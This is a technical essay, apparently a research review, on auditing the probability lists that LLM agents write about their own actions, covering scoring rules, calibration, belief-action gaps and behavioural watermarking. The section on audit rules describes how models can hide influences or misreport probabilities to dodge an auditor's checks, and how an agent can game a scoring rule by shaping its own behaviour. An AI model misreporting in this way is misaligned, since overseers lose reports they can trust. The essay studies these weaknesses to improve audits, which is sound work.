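They consider the comparison between the last two columns the important one, and call the tiny gap indirect evidence that the list "faithfully reflects the underlying planning tendencies". If that were right, an auditor could check a list's fidelity by comparing success rates, without rerunning any situation hundreds of times.

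The inference depends on how the baseline chooses its actions, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the baseline follows the usual loop of reasoning and acting and outputs an action directly, so it chooses according to P*. An appendix calls it the "elicited baseline" and says it uses the same elicitation interface as the watermarked agent. If that means both agents write lists and programs draw from them, then both follow P, and their success rates should match no matter how badly P misrepresents the original agent.

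The appendix's description seems more likely. The appendix uses the "no list" agent to isolate the effect of asking for probabilities, which would make little sense if the baseline hadn't been asked for them either. The baseline and the watermarked agent also differed by only 0.2% in tokens per step on ALFWorld's standard tasks, although an agent that lists every available command should write more than one that gives a single action. The token counts are weak evidence, since they may include a long prompt that would hide the difference.

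Even if the baseline did choose for itself, equal success rates wouldn't show that the behaviour was the same. Suppose the ticket agent can book through the airline's own site or through a reseller, and either route succeeds 90 times in 100. When the agent chooses for itself, it uses the airline's site 95 times in 100, but its list gives each route a probability of 0.50, an error of 0.45 in total variation. A program that draws from the list still gets the ticket 90 times in 100, but it sends customers' card details to the reseller ten times as often.

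More generally, let q_a be the chance of success after action a, and assume that the agent behaves the same way from then on. The change in success from drawing one action from the list is

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = \sum_a \big(P(a) - P^*(a)\big)\,q_a$$

The differences between P and P* add up to zero, so if every action is equally likely to lead to success, the success rate does not change, however large the individual differences are. Their effects can also cancel when some actions are more likely to succeed than others. The change in the success rate can never exceed the total variation distance between P and P*, so a large change would prove that the list is wrong. A change of 0.2 percentage points proves only that the distance is at least 0.002.

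Huang and colleagues also ran a cruder watermark that serves as a useful control because it distorts the probabilities on purpose. At each step it favours a secret half of the actions, multiplying their weights by about 7.4 before rescaling. If it favoured Book and Check-in in the ticket list, Search would fall from 0.40 to 0.12. On ToolBench, 67% of this agent's choices came from the favoured half, compared with an average of about 50% for an undistorted agent, so its distribution was off by at least 0.17 on average. It still completed 58.5% of the tasks, only 1.4 points below the baseline.

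On ALFWorld's standard tasks, the same distortion cut success from 89.5% to 78.8%. A bad distribution can apparently lower success rates noticeably in long household chores, where one wrong turn may waste many steps, but it barely changes them on ToolBench. The close match on ToolBench is therefore almost no evidence that the listed probabilities are faithful. The match on ALFWorld is somewhat better evidence that drawing from the list does no serious harm. Its margin of error is about four points if the 420 runs per agent were independent.

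The first column doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a list, because the agent without a list also differed in always taking its top option. Such an agent may keep trying to open a locked drawer, while a random draw could get it out of the loop. Some or all of the 6-point gain on ALFWorld's standard tasks could therefore come from the randomness.

### Does the request itself change the choice?

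Two studies from 2026 looked at how a model's choices changed when it was no longer asked for some intermediate output. That output wasn't probabilities in either study, but the results show what an overall score can hide.

In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether an assistant should use, ignore or update stored information about a user, or ask the user a question. They compared a prompt for the decision alone with a matched prompt that also required a label for the state of the information, such as "Conflicting-or-Superseded". Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was 44.0% without the label and 44.6% with it, a difference well within chance variation.

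The choices behind that figure changed a lot. With the label, Llama used the information 17.5 percentage points more often when that was correct, but it asked the user in only 0.8% of the cases where it should have, down from 15.0% without the label. GPT-OSS-120B asked more often in such cases with the label, rising from 10.8% to 15.8%. An auditor who compared only Llama's two accuracy figures would have concluded that the extra field made no difference and missed the drop in how often Llama checked with its user.

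*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used models to imitate participants in psychology experiments. In the full method, the model first rates the participant's state on six scales, including trust and inner conflict, and a separate call makes the decision from those ratings. Without the rating step, the simulated participants cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and paid more often for information about an opponent. They were also more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled the boxes according to its forecast of the player's choice.

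This is weaker evidence of reactivity, because removing the ratings also changed the model's input when it made the decision. The deciding call was given the ratings but not the participant's personality description in the full method, and the description but no ratings in the shortened one. This difference in input may have changed the choices, whether or not being asked for ratings had any effect.

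Asking a model for its beliefs can also change how it acts. In *Exploit or conform?* (2026), models played games after learning how many people in their community believed in cooperating. Having a model state its own belief changed how strongly the community's beliefs affected its cooperation.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* is still the main evidence on the other side. It found no significant effect of asking instruction-tuned models for their confidence, and it compared internal probabilities as well as accuracy, so it is less likely to have missed a shift like Llama's. But asking for a probability list seems more likely to affect what a model does than asking for a single number about its confidence in an answer, because the model has to go through every action it could take, including some it might not otherwise have considered.

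*Don't Ask* (2026) points to the standard remedy in research on people, which is to add a comparison condition that differs only in the act of measuring. For an agent, that means starting from the same saved situations, with the same sampling settings, and running three versions:

1. The agent chooses without any request for a list.
2. The agent writes a list and then chooses for itself.
3. The agent writes a list and a program draws from it.

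The auditor should compare how often each version takes each action, since success rates can miss the differences. If the agent acts differently when it has to list probabilities but still chooses for itself, the difference is reactivity. Any further change when a program draws the action from the list comes from letting the program choose. An owner who wants to replace the existing agent with the version that draws from the list should compare those two directly, because tests of the old agent apply to the new one only to the extent that both take each action equally often.

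In the second version, the agent can read the list it has just written, which could distort its choice. If it treats the list as Foster's models treated their instructions, it will take the top entry nearly every time, even in situations where it would have varied its choice without the list.

If the owner wants to keep the existing agent, the auditor can copy the conversation and ask for the list in the copy. The working agent never sees the request, so its choices aren't affected. The list may still be wrong about those choices, and each list requires an extra call to the model. Copying doesn't help when a program draws the action from the list, because the list then determines the action even if the model wrote it in a copy.

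## Testing a list when the true distribution cannot be measured

Sometimes an auditor has only a log, because the owner may have retired the agent or kept too little of each conversation to restart it. For each situation, the log contains one list and one action, which is almost no evidence about that list. If the ticket agent listed Modify at 0.08 and then modified the booking, the list could still be exactly right. The auditor needs many steps to get useful evidence, and that evidence is about the lists as a group.

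### Scoring a list against the action taken

Two standard scores penalise a list for giving a low probability to what the agent then did. The log score uses only the probability of the action taken, a_t. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over the whole list, counting the action taken as 1 and the others as 0:

$$S_{\log}=-\ln P(a_t),\qquad S_{\text{Brier}}=\sum_a\big(P(a)-\mathbf{1}[a=a_t]\big)^2$$

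Lower is better for both scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a score strictly proper if the true distribution gets a better average score than every other forecast. Both scores are strictly proper. The table applies them to the ticket agent, averaged over its true distribution.

| List | Log score if it searches | Log score if it modifies | Average log score | Average Brier score |
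|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.36 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Elicited list | 0.92 | 2.53 | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| Elicited list, with Modify's 0.08 moved to Search | 0.73 | infinite | infinite | 0.53 |
| Everything on Search | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.60 |
| Even split | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

The elicited list's average log score is 1.12, and the best possible average is 0.89. The difference, 0.23, is the list's KL divergence from the true distribution. An auditor who has only a log of the agent's choices can calculate the 1.12 but not the 0.89, and a perfect list from an agent whose choices vary more could also average 1.12. The auditor can therefore use scores to rank several lists for the same steps, such as the agent's own and a second model's, but not to establish that the best-scoring list is faithful.

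The two scores may also rank lists differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can do this with imperfect forecasts even when data are unlimited. In the table, moving Modify's 0.08 to Search improves the Brier score, but it leaves Modify at zero and so makes the log score infinite, as it did the KL divergence. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting its log-score results to forecasts without zeros.

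*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, shows that the log score is no longer proper if every probability below 0.001 is treated as 0.001. Suppose an agent takes some action one time in 2,000. Its list gets the same credit for that action whether it gives 0.0005 or 0, so the agent can improve the list's score by writing 0 and adding the difference to another action. The Brier score needs no such minimum, and an auditor who uses it can count separately how often the agent took an action listed at zero.

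A list that misstates P* can also score better than an accurate one when the list and the action follow from the same reasoning. Suppose the ticket agent reasons first, then lists Search at 0.9 or 0.1 and searches with that probability. Counting only Search against everything else, those lists average 0.33, which is better than the 0.61 for a list that always gave the true 0.70. If the agent wrote the 0.9 and 0.1 lists in a separate copy of the conversation, with fresh reasoning, they would average 0.98. An auditor interested in P* should therefore score lists from separate copies, if the log has them.

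### Calibrated overall and wrong at every step

To check calibration, an auditor gathers every entry of about 0.40 from all the lists and counts how often the agent took the action in question. It should be about 40% of the time. The usual summary sorts N entries into bins and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar P_b-\bar y_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of entries in bin b, P̄_b is their average probability, and ȳ_b is the share that came true. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) gives this figure only for contrast with other measures, because it depends on the number of bins. Models tend to write only a few round numbers, so entries can often be grouped by their exact values instead.

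Calibration can be perfect even when every list is wrong, because it pools choices from different situations, as did the counts that hid Gemma 4's fixed choices in Foster's experiment. Suppose an agent always picks A in half of its situations and always picks B in the other half, but lists 0.50 for each every time. In a log of 1,000 steps, it picks A 500 times and B 500 times, so the calibration error is zero, although every list is off by 0.50 in total variation.

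The scores don't help here, because each step has a log score of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.50, exactly as it would if the agent really tossed a coin. Aggarwal also splits the Brier score into miscalibration, minus resolution, plus the overall variety of the outcomes. Resolution is how much the outcomes differ between groups of steps with different lists, so it is zero for this agent, whose lists are all the same. The auditor still can't tell whether the agent itself distinguishes between situations.

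*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) describes the same problem for models' confidence in their answers. Within a group of answers, some are more likely to be right than the stated confidence and others less, so the errors cancel. This hidden error is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that image and language models can have high grouping loss even when they are well calibrated.

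An auditor can look for this error by training a program to predict the agent's action from the text of the situation. On steps held out of the training, the auditor compares the average log scores of the lists, P, and of the program's predictions, R:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln P(a)]-\mathbb{E}[-\ln R(a)]=\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(P^*\|P)-\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(P^*\|R)\le\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(P^*\|P)$$

The bars mean averages over situations. The agent's randomness adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels when they are subtracted. If the program's score is 0.2 nats per step lower than the lists' score, the lists' average divergence from P* is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. For the agent that picks A or B, a program that found the rule would score 0, compared with 0.69 for the lists. But if the program doesn't score better than the lists, the lists may be good or the program may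 be bad. The estimate in *Beyond calibration* has the same limitation because it is a lower bound, so it can show that a forecaster is bad but not that it is good.

No statistical method fully removes this limitation. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied the case where each situation occurs only once and has one yes-or-no outcome. Without assumptions about how situations relate to each other, a valid confidence interval for the probability in a given situation can't keep shrinking towards zero width, however long the log is.

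According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), however, the intervals can shrink when enough situations repeat, as they do if the number of distinct situations is well below the square of the number of log entries. A log of 1,000 steps spread evenly over 50,000 situations contains about ten repeated pairs. The agent that picks A or B would act the same way both times in all ten pairs, which would happen only about one time in 1,000 if its 50/50 lists were right. But conversations rarely repeat word for word after the first step or two, so most of an agent's later steps will have no such pairs.

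None of these tests measures how well the lists describe the agent's own choices if a program drew the actions from the lists, because the lists are then accurate by construction. The ticket agent's list would get an average log score of 1.45 whatever the agent would have done by itself. An auditor therefore has to find out how the system chose its actions before scoring anything.

### Testing stated beliefs against decisions

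*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* offers a more formal test for cases where nobody can observe the quantity of interest. It tests stated beliefs about the world (here, the probability that a patient is ill), not lists of the model's own actions.

If p is the stated probability, a the action and θ whether the patient is really ill, its first condition, that the belief holds all the decision-relevant information, becomes

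$$a\perp\theta\mid p$$

In words, the action carries no further information about the illness once the stated probability is known. In an invented example, a model states a 30% probability of illness for each patient in a group. Of the patients it diagnoses as ill, half are ill, compared with 20% of the rest. Its diagnoses therefore contain information about the illness that the stated probability does not.

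The second condition is that choices must shift consistently as the belief rises. Let q_a(p) be the probability of action a when the stated belief is p, and d_a how much more valuable that action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. For any two beliefs p < p′,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\;\le\;\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

The researchers sort the stated beliefs into five bins, compute the share of each action in each bin, and search for any set of values d that would make the sum rise from bin to bin. They do this without assuming they know what the model values.

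The study used four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. It tested four model settings: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Each model received 200 cases per task, five times each, and could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. It stated its belief in one conversation and made its decision in another, so neither could influence the other.

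| Model setting | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Tasks with strictly consistent shifts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

All 16 pairs of model and task failed the first test, because the actions carried detectable extra information. Recalibrating the stated beliefs didn't help. The table's second column shows how much the action improved a prediction of the illness that already used the stated belief. The gain was small for the strongest models and clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs.

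Some of the failure may come from variation in the model's answers, which had a standard deviation of about 0.10 for the same question. If the model reached 0.25 in the conversation where it reported its belief and 0.40 in the one where it decided, the decision would reflect a belief it never reported. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities generally predict decisions better when both follow the same piece of reasoning, sometimes much better. Using separate conversations prevents contamination, but it also makes an honest report look less complete.

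On the second test, nine of the 16 pairs showed a strict shift. Six were consistent with a weak shift, in which choices may stay the same as the belief rises. The remaining pair, Llama on the fever task, was inconsistent with even a weak shift. No model showed a strict shift on diabetes. A later paper by the same group notes that in some settings models almost always deferred, and an agent that always makes the same choice cannot show a strict shift.

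If an agent passes both tests, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision-maker who sincerely holds the stated beliefs. The researchers describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it, and say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass. Even a simple misreport could pass. If a model always reported half of its real belief, both tests would miss it, because the halved number would contain the same information and rise and fall with the real one.

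### What carries over to lists of actions

The first condition has a useful counterpart for action lists. Once an auditor knows the list, the rest of the situation x should give no further help in predicting the action. The agent that picks A or B fails this completely. If lists written in separate copies of the conversation meet this condition and are also calibrated, they are faithful:

$$P^*(a\mid x)=\Pr(a\mid x,P)=\Pr(a\mid P)=P(a)$$

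The middle step is the difficult one. An auditor can check particular features, such as the price of a ticket or the order of the tools, but Barber's result means that the auditor can't rule out every feature using a log of unrepeated situations.

The second condition is far too weak for an action list. It only requires that a belief move choices in a consistent direction, so an agent that switches from searching to paying at some threshold satisfies it. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models act almost as if they had such a threshold. If one of these models reported its beliefs when asked for its choice probabilities, its lists would be badly wrong, though it might pass every belief test.

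Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also found that models' actions did not match their beliefs. They had three open-weight models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and decoded each model's estimate of that strategy from its activations. The best reply to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The same pattern held for the estimates the models wrote out.

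In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b navigating a grid with a key and a locked door. They measured how much value its moves lost compared with the best move under its decoded belief. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, although the model's decoded belief about its location became less precise. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway.

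Aggarwal's result is the most worrying for an auditor who relies on stated probabilities. Aggarwal gave twelve models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price would rise over ten trading days. The models could make a prediction, search for more information or decline. Adding a professional-looking panel of market indicators raised the share of predictions from 6.5% to 54.0%, but the stated probabilities barely moved, so someone monitoring only those probabilities would have missed the change. When Aggarwal asked models to classify a question as knowable or not before acting, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and made a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases. This suggests that asking models about a question before they act strongly affects what they do, though the request here was for a classification, not a list of probabilities.

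### Fitting preferences to the logged choices

An auditor can also estimate choice probabilities from the log without using the agent's lists. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because it infers what someone values from what they choose. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied it to the same four diagnosis tasks. They assumed that a model attaches a cost to each kind of mistake and to deferring, and tends to choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

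$$\Pr(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\bar\ell(a,x)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\bar\ell(a',x)}}$$

where ℓ̄ is the expected cost of an action under the stated belief. They then found the costs that made the logged decisions most probable.

In an invented example, missing an illness has a loss of 4, a false alarm 1 and deferring 0.5. At a stated belief of 30% that the patient is ill, the expected loss is 1.2 for ruling the illness out, 0.7 for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring. The formula turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.35 and 0.43, which gives a complete list of action probabilities without asking the agent to write one.

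Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their costs, once in general and once for particular cases. The table shows how often each set of costs correctly predicted the action the model took.

| Model setting | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per case | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
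| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. With only three costs to adjust, this advantage probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But the percentages only count how often the favoured action was right, so they don't show that the fitted probabilities are accurate.

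The study also contains evidence of reactivity. When the researchers put a model's own earlier probability into the decision prompt, the match with fitted costs rose to between 85% and 100%, but the fitted cost of deferring also rose.

*PriceBench* (2026) estimates how sensitive 28 AI models are to price, and how much they will pay for particular features, from their bookings alone. For an agent like the ticket agent, a choice model of this kind could serve as the predictor that competes with the agent's lists.

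Its weakness is that someone has to guess which features matter and how they combine. Okcu and colleagues fitted a similar model to gpt-oss-20b's moves, and it predicted only 45.2% of held-out moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from. Many unfaithful lists would pass a test that relied on such a poor predictor. Errors in the fitted values may also explain part of the gap the study found between belief and action.

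### When the audit affects the report

A proper score makes honesty the best policy only if the checking doesn't depend on the report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, examined what happens when it does. Their models reported how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, and an auditor tested some of the parts by changing them and seeing whether the answer changed. The auditor scored each tested report p_j against the measured influence with a Brier score. If the auditor tests part j with probability σ_j, the model's expected penalty for it is

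$$\sigma_j\left[(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right]$$

where Δ_j is the true influence and n the number of changes tried. The second term is measurement noise, and even an honest report pays it.

If an auditor runs most tests on the parts that a model reports as important, the model can avoid the penalty by reporting that nothing is important. In simulations, an agent that maximised its score under this rule reported 36.9% of the influences as zero. When the tests didn't depend on the report, the agent was always truthful. When the auditor reserved 10% of the tests to spread evenly over all parts, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

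Real models responded less cleverly. Five of them switched between hiding and honesty almost every time when the prompt stated the payoff of each option, but did so much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule. Similarly, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* found that telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 their probabilities would be scored by squared error changed their answers no more than asking again did, though it changed Llama's considerably.

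An auditor of action lists could easily create the same incentive by investigating only the steps where the agent lists a notable chance of a dangerous action. The agent then does best by listing that chance as zero. Checking some steps at random helps, but 10% may not be enough. Suppose the dangerous action has a true probability of 0.01 in every situation, and the auditor reruns each selected situation 120 times. By the formula above, honesty beats writing zero everywhere only if the auditor picks at least 45% of the situations at random. The threshold is this high because hiding a 1% risk adds only 0.0001 to the squared error, and sampling noise from the reruns adds almost as much.

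Another problem arises when the agent writes a list and then acts, because it fully controls the outcome it is forecasting. Proper scores assume that forecasters can't influence what they forecast, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. If the ticket agent listed Search at 1 and always searched, its log score would be a perfect 0, compared with 0.89 for an honest list of its current choice probabilities. The list would be accurate, but only because the agent had changed the behavior the auditor set out to describe.

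*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scores can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs scores that avoid it for yes-or-no forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that if there are two outcomes and the report has a bounded influence on them, a suitable score can bring the highest-scoring report in expectation as close as desired to one that is accurate once made. No score can guarantee this for more than two outcomes, and most agents have more than two actions.

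If a developer asks for the list in a copy of the conversation, the agent can't fit its action to the list. But training the model on its score would still reward predictable choices, and could make the model more predictable in every copy.

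## Using the list to carry a watermark

A company that sells access to an agent may need to show that its agent produced a disputed log. A behavioural watermark can provide evidence by hiding an identifier in the agent's choices. Someone with a secret key can then read the identifier back. AgentMark-F, the version of AgentMark that Huang and colleagues built and tested, uses an elicited list of probabilities at every step to decide which actions can carry the identifier and how much of it they carry.

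### From the list to an action

Drawing an action from a list requires random numbers. AgentMark-F replaces some of these numbers with bits of the identifier and generates the rest from the secret key so that a verifier can reproduce them.

For the ticket agent, the program sorts the five actions from most to least probable and cuts the list into horizontal layers. Every action has a probability of at least 0.08, so the bottom layer is 0.08 high and contains all five. The top four actions each have at least 0.04 more, so the next layer is 0.04 high and contains those four. The layers continue in this way up to the top one, which contains only Search. Each layer becomes a bin of equally likely actions, and its weight is its height times the number of actions in it.

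| Actions in the bin | Height | Weight | Cumulative weight | Average bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Search, Book | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Search, Book, Pay | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Search, Book, Pay, Check-in | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 2 |
| All five | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

Next, the program hashes the secret key together with the step's context (its number, observation and history). Hashing turns this text into a number that changes completely if any character changes. That number seeds a random number generator. In Huang and colleagues' example, the first random number is 0.62, which is above 0.60 in the cumulative column, so the program picks the bin with all five actions.

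The identifier bits now pick the action inside the bin, where the positions run from 0 (Search) to 4 (Modify). The next two bits are 01. The generator supplies a mask of 11, which flips both bits to give 10, which is binary for 2. A second random number, 0.27, gives a shift of 1 (0.27 × 5, rounded down). Adding this shift to 2 gives position 3, which is Check-in. Two bits can distinguish only four of the five positions, so when the masked bits are 11, the program reads a third bit to choose between the two positions left over.

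A verifier with the same key, context and list gets the same bin, shift and mask. Check-in is at position 3, and subtracting the shift gives 2, which is 10 in binary. Removing the mask from 10 gives back 01.

Each bit that AgentMark-F embeds is the sum, modulo 2, of identifier bits selected by the key, so it gives the verifier one linear equation. The verifier can solve for the identifier from any large enough set of equations, whichever steps are missing from the log. With Δ more equations than the identifier has bits, the chance that the equations don't determine it is at most 2^−Δ. The extra equations also guard against false matches. In simulations with a 128-bit identifier, 0.4% of unmarked logs passed the check with eight extra equations, and none of 1,000 passed with 14 or more.

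### Why each action keeps its listed probability

Number the actions from most to least probable, so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, and set pₙ₊₁ = 0. Bin k contains the top k actions and has weight wₖ = k(pₖ − pₖ₊₁). The shift is equally likely to take any of its k values, so each action in the bin has a chance of 1/k, whatever the identifier bits are. Action i appears in bins i to n, which gives

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{w_i}{i}+\frac{w_{i+1}}{i+1}+\dots+\frac{w_n}{n}=(p_i-p_{i+1})+(p_{i+1}-p_{i+2})+\dots+(p_n-0)=p_i$$

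because all the intermediate terms cancel. Check-in, for instance, gets 0.16/4 + 0.40/5 = 0.12, its probability in the list.

This is an average over all the random numbers that different keys could produce, but an owner normally uses one key, which always produces the same numbers for the same context. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) explains that when a context repeats in watermarked text, the sampler selects the same token again, so whole sequences can have the wrong probabilities even if each individual choice has the right one.

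The same thing could happen to agents. If a thousand customers open with an identical request and the model writes the same list each time, the program takes the same action for all of them, instead of searching about 400 times and checking in about 120 times. In the OASIS social network, Huang and colleagues base the context on the agent's three most recent actions. If an agent has just liked three posts and the program draws another like, its last three actions are still likes, so the context hasn't changed. The agent will keep liking posts until its list changes enough to alter the draw. If the list gives a like a probability of 0.7, independent draws would produce ten more likes in a row only about 3% of the time.

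One remedy is to sample normally whenever a context repeats, though those steps then carry no bits. Rahaman and colleagues put a fresh session identifier into their key. Doing the same in AgentMark-F would at least stop different customers from sharing random numbers.

Neither the proof nor the decoder uses P*. Even if the list misdescribes the agent, or a programmer made it up, the verifier still recovers every bit, because both sides use the same list. Successful decoding is therefore not evidence that the list is faithful, and the watermark may have changed the agent's behavior a great deal.

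### Flatter lists carry more

A choice can carry at most as many bits as its entropy, so if an agent always takes the same action, its choices carry none. The ticket agent's elicited list has an entropy of 2.10 bits, compared with 1.29 for its true distribution.

AgentMark-F carries somewhat less than the entropy, because choosing the bin uses up some of the variety without conveying anything about the identifier. A bin of n actions, with k the whole-number part of log₂ n, carries on average

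$$k+\frac{n-2^k}{2^k}\ \text{bits}$$

For five actions this is 2.25, because the program reads a third bit only when the first two are 11, which happens one time in four. Huang and colleagues' formula gives 2.4, which can't be right, since a choice among five actions has at most 2.32 bits of entropy. The formula treats the five codes as equally common, but random bits produce each three-bit code half as often as each two-bit code.

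| | Elicited list | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.10 bits | 1.29 bits |
| Average carried by AgentMark-F | 1.56 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Similar steps needed for 8 bits | about 5 | about 12 |

The unfaithful list more than doubles the capacity, and the extra bits come from actions the agent would rarely have taken. At the extreme, an agent that would always search if left alone, but lists five actions at 0.20 each, carries 2.25 bits per step and does something other than search four times in five. An owner who tries several elicitation prompts and keeps the one with the highest capacity could easily end up with the least faithful list.

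How a developer obtains the probabilities can matter a lot here. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, compared asking for a list with scoring the options by their token probabilities. Across steps, the entropies from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.13, so knowing that a step looked like an open choice under one method barely helped predict whether it would under the other. They conclude that capacity is undefined until someone specifies the elicitation method.

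This makes capacity hard to compare between models. On ALFWorld's standard tasks, AgentMark-F carried 1.19 bits per step with DeepSeek-Chat and 2.28 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Huang and colleagues attribute Gemini's larger capacity to broader planning distributions. But they measured breadth only in the lists Gemini wrote, so Gemini may write flatter lists without making more varied choices.

In all 36 combinations of task type and model, the average number of bits carried was below the average entropy of the lists, as the theory requires. (Several of these averages are below one bit, although the paper describes them as covering only steps that carried at least one, so its selection of steps must have been looser than that.)

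Capacity is low in tasks with few real choices. On ToolBench, DeepSeek-Chat carried an average of 4.93 bits per task, too few even for the 8-bit identifier that Huang and colleagues used there. A 128-bit identifier with eight spare equations would need about 28 such tasks. Ji and colleagues ran AgentMark's released code on 30 groups of 20 ToolBench runs with small open-weight models. The groups held between 14 and 112 bits, and seven could not carry the standard 64-bit identifier. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only about 1.4 usable decisions per ToolBench task, compared with 23 to 25 on ALFWorld.

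Failed elicitation can raise the watermark's capacity. Both Ji and colleagues and Gao and colleagues substitute an even split when they can't obtain a proper list. An even split has the highest possible entropy, so the steps where the model's reply was unreadable have the most capacity in the log, but the program picks the agent's action at those steps without knowing the model's preferences. Ji and colleagues report using the even split in fewer than 4.4% of cases for every model.

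### When the verifier has to rebuild the list

A verifier who lacks the original list could give the model the same situation and ask again, but the new list would have to match the old one very closely. Suppose the rebuilt ticket list has Check-in at 0.14 and Pay at 0.13, instead of 0.12 and 0.15. The total variation distance is only 0.02, which would hardly matter to someone auditing behaviour, but the two actions have swapped places in the sorted order. The random number 0.62 still selects the five-action bin, where Check-in is now at position 2. The verifier subtracts the shift, removes the mask and reads 10, getting both bits wrong.

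Lost or reworded observations cause more damage. In their rewording test, Huang and colleagues also measured how often the action and the embedded bits stayed the same. They ran DeepSeek-Chat on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and reworded only the description of the current situation, leaving the earlier history unchanged.

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence between the lists | 0 | 3.227 |
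| Steps with the same action | 100% | 49.45% |
| Marked steps with the same bits | 100% | 16.84% |

Even the 16.84% may include some luck, since a wrong list can produce the right one or two bits by chance.

The test is also easier than real use. Ji and colleagues found that the released script keeps the step's key fixed for both wordings, so the result measures only how much the list drifted. In normal use, each step's key is a hash of the context, so one changed word in the observation would give the verifier a different bin, shift and mask. The recovered bits would then be unrelated to the identifier, even if the rebuilt list were perfect.

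Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier could still succeed by combining the surviving steps of a long log. That seems optimistic for the decoder they describe, which handles missing bits well but not wrong ones. The verifier can't tell which steps survived, so it may use wrong bits, and a few of these can make the decoder's equations unsolvable or yield the wrong identifier. With an 8-bit identifier, the verifier could instead try all 256 possibilities and see which one satisfies the most equations. This might work if enough of the recovered bits were right, but the rewording test didn't include it.

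Storing the original list and observation avoids these problems, but it doesn't help if the list was unfaithful when the agent wrote it. An unfaithful list is also harder to detect than a lost one, because decoding still works perfectly instead of failing.

### What a biased watermark costs

The cruder "red-green" watermark that Huang and colleagues ran for comparison derives from *Agent Guide*. Its verifier counts how often the agent chose from the secretly favoured half of the actions, which doesn't require the probabilities. However, the method can only detect a watermark, not recover an identifier from it.

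On ALFWorld's standard tasks, the biased method cut the success rate from 89.5% to 78.8% and lengthened successful runs from an average of 19.7 steps to 26.1. The largest drop in success, from 78.5% to 60.6%, was on the longest chore, which requires finding two objects and putting both away. On chores that involve cleaning an object first, the biased agent succeeded more often than the baseline (94.4% against 87.3%).

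The overall drop of 10.7 points is probably too large. The two agents were apparently scored on different mixes of the six kinds of chore, since no single mix can produce both the baseline's 89.5% and the biased agent's 78.8% from the paper's success rates for each kind. With any mix that gives the baseline its 89.5%, the biased agent would succeed at least 81.6% of the time, so the drop would be at most about eight points. In their own tests, Gao and colleagues found that a red-green watermark caused a drop of up to 8.1 points.

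Both of Huang and colleagues' watermarks start from an elicited list, so the comparison leaves open how much harm the list's own errors do.

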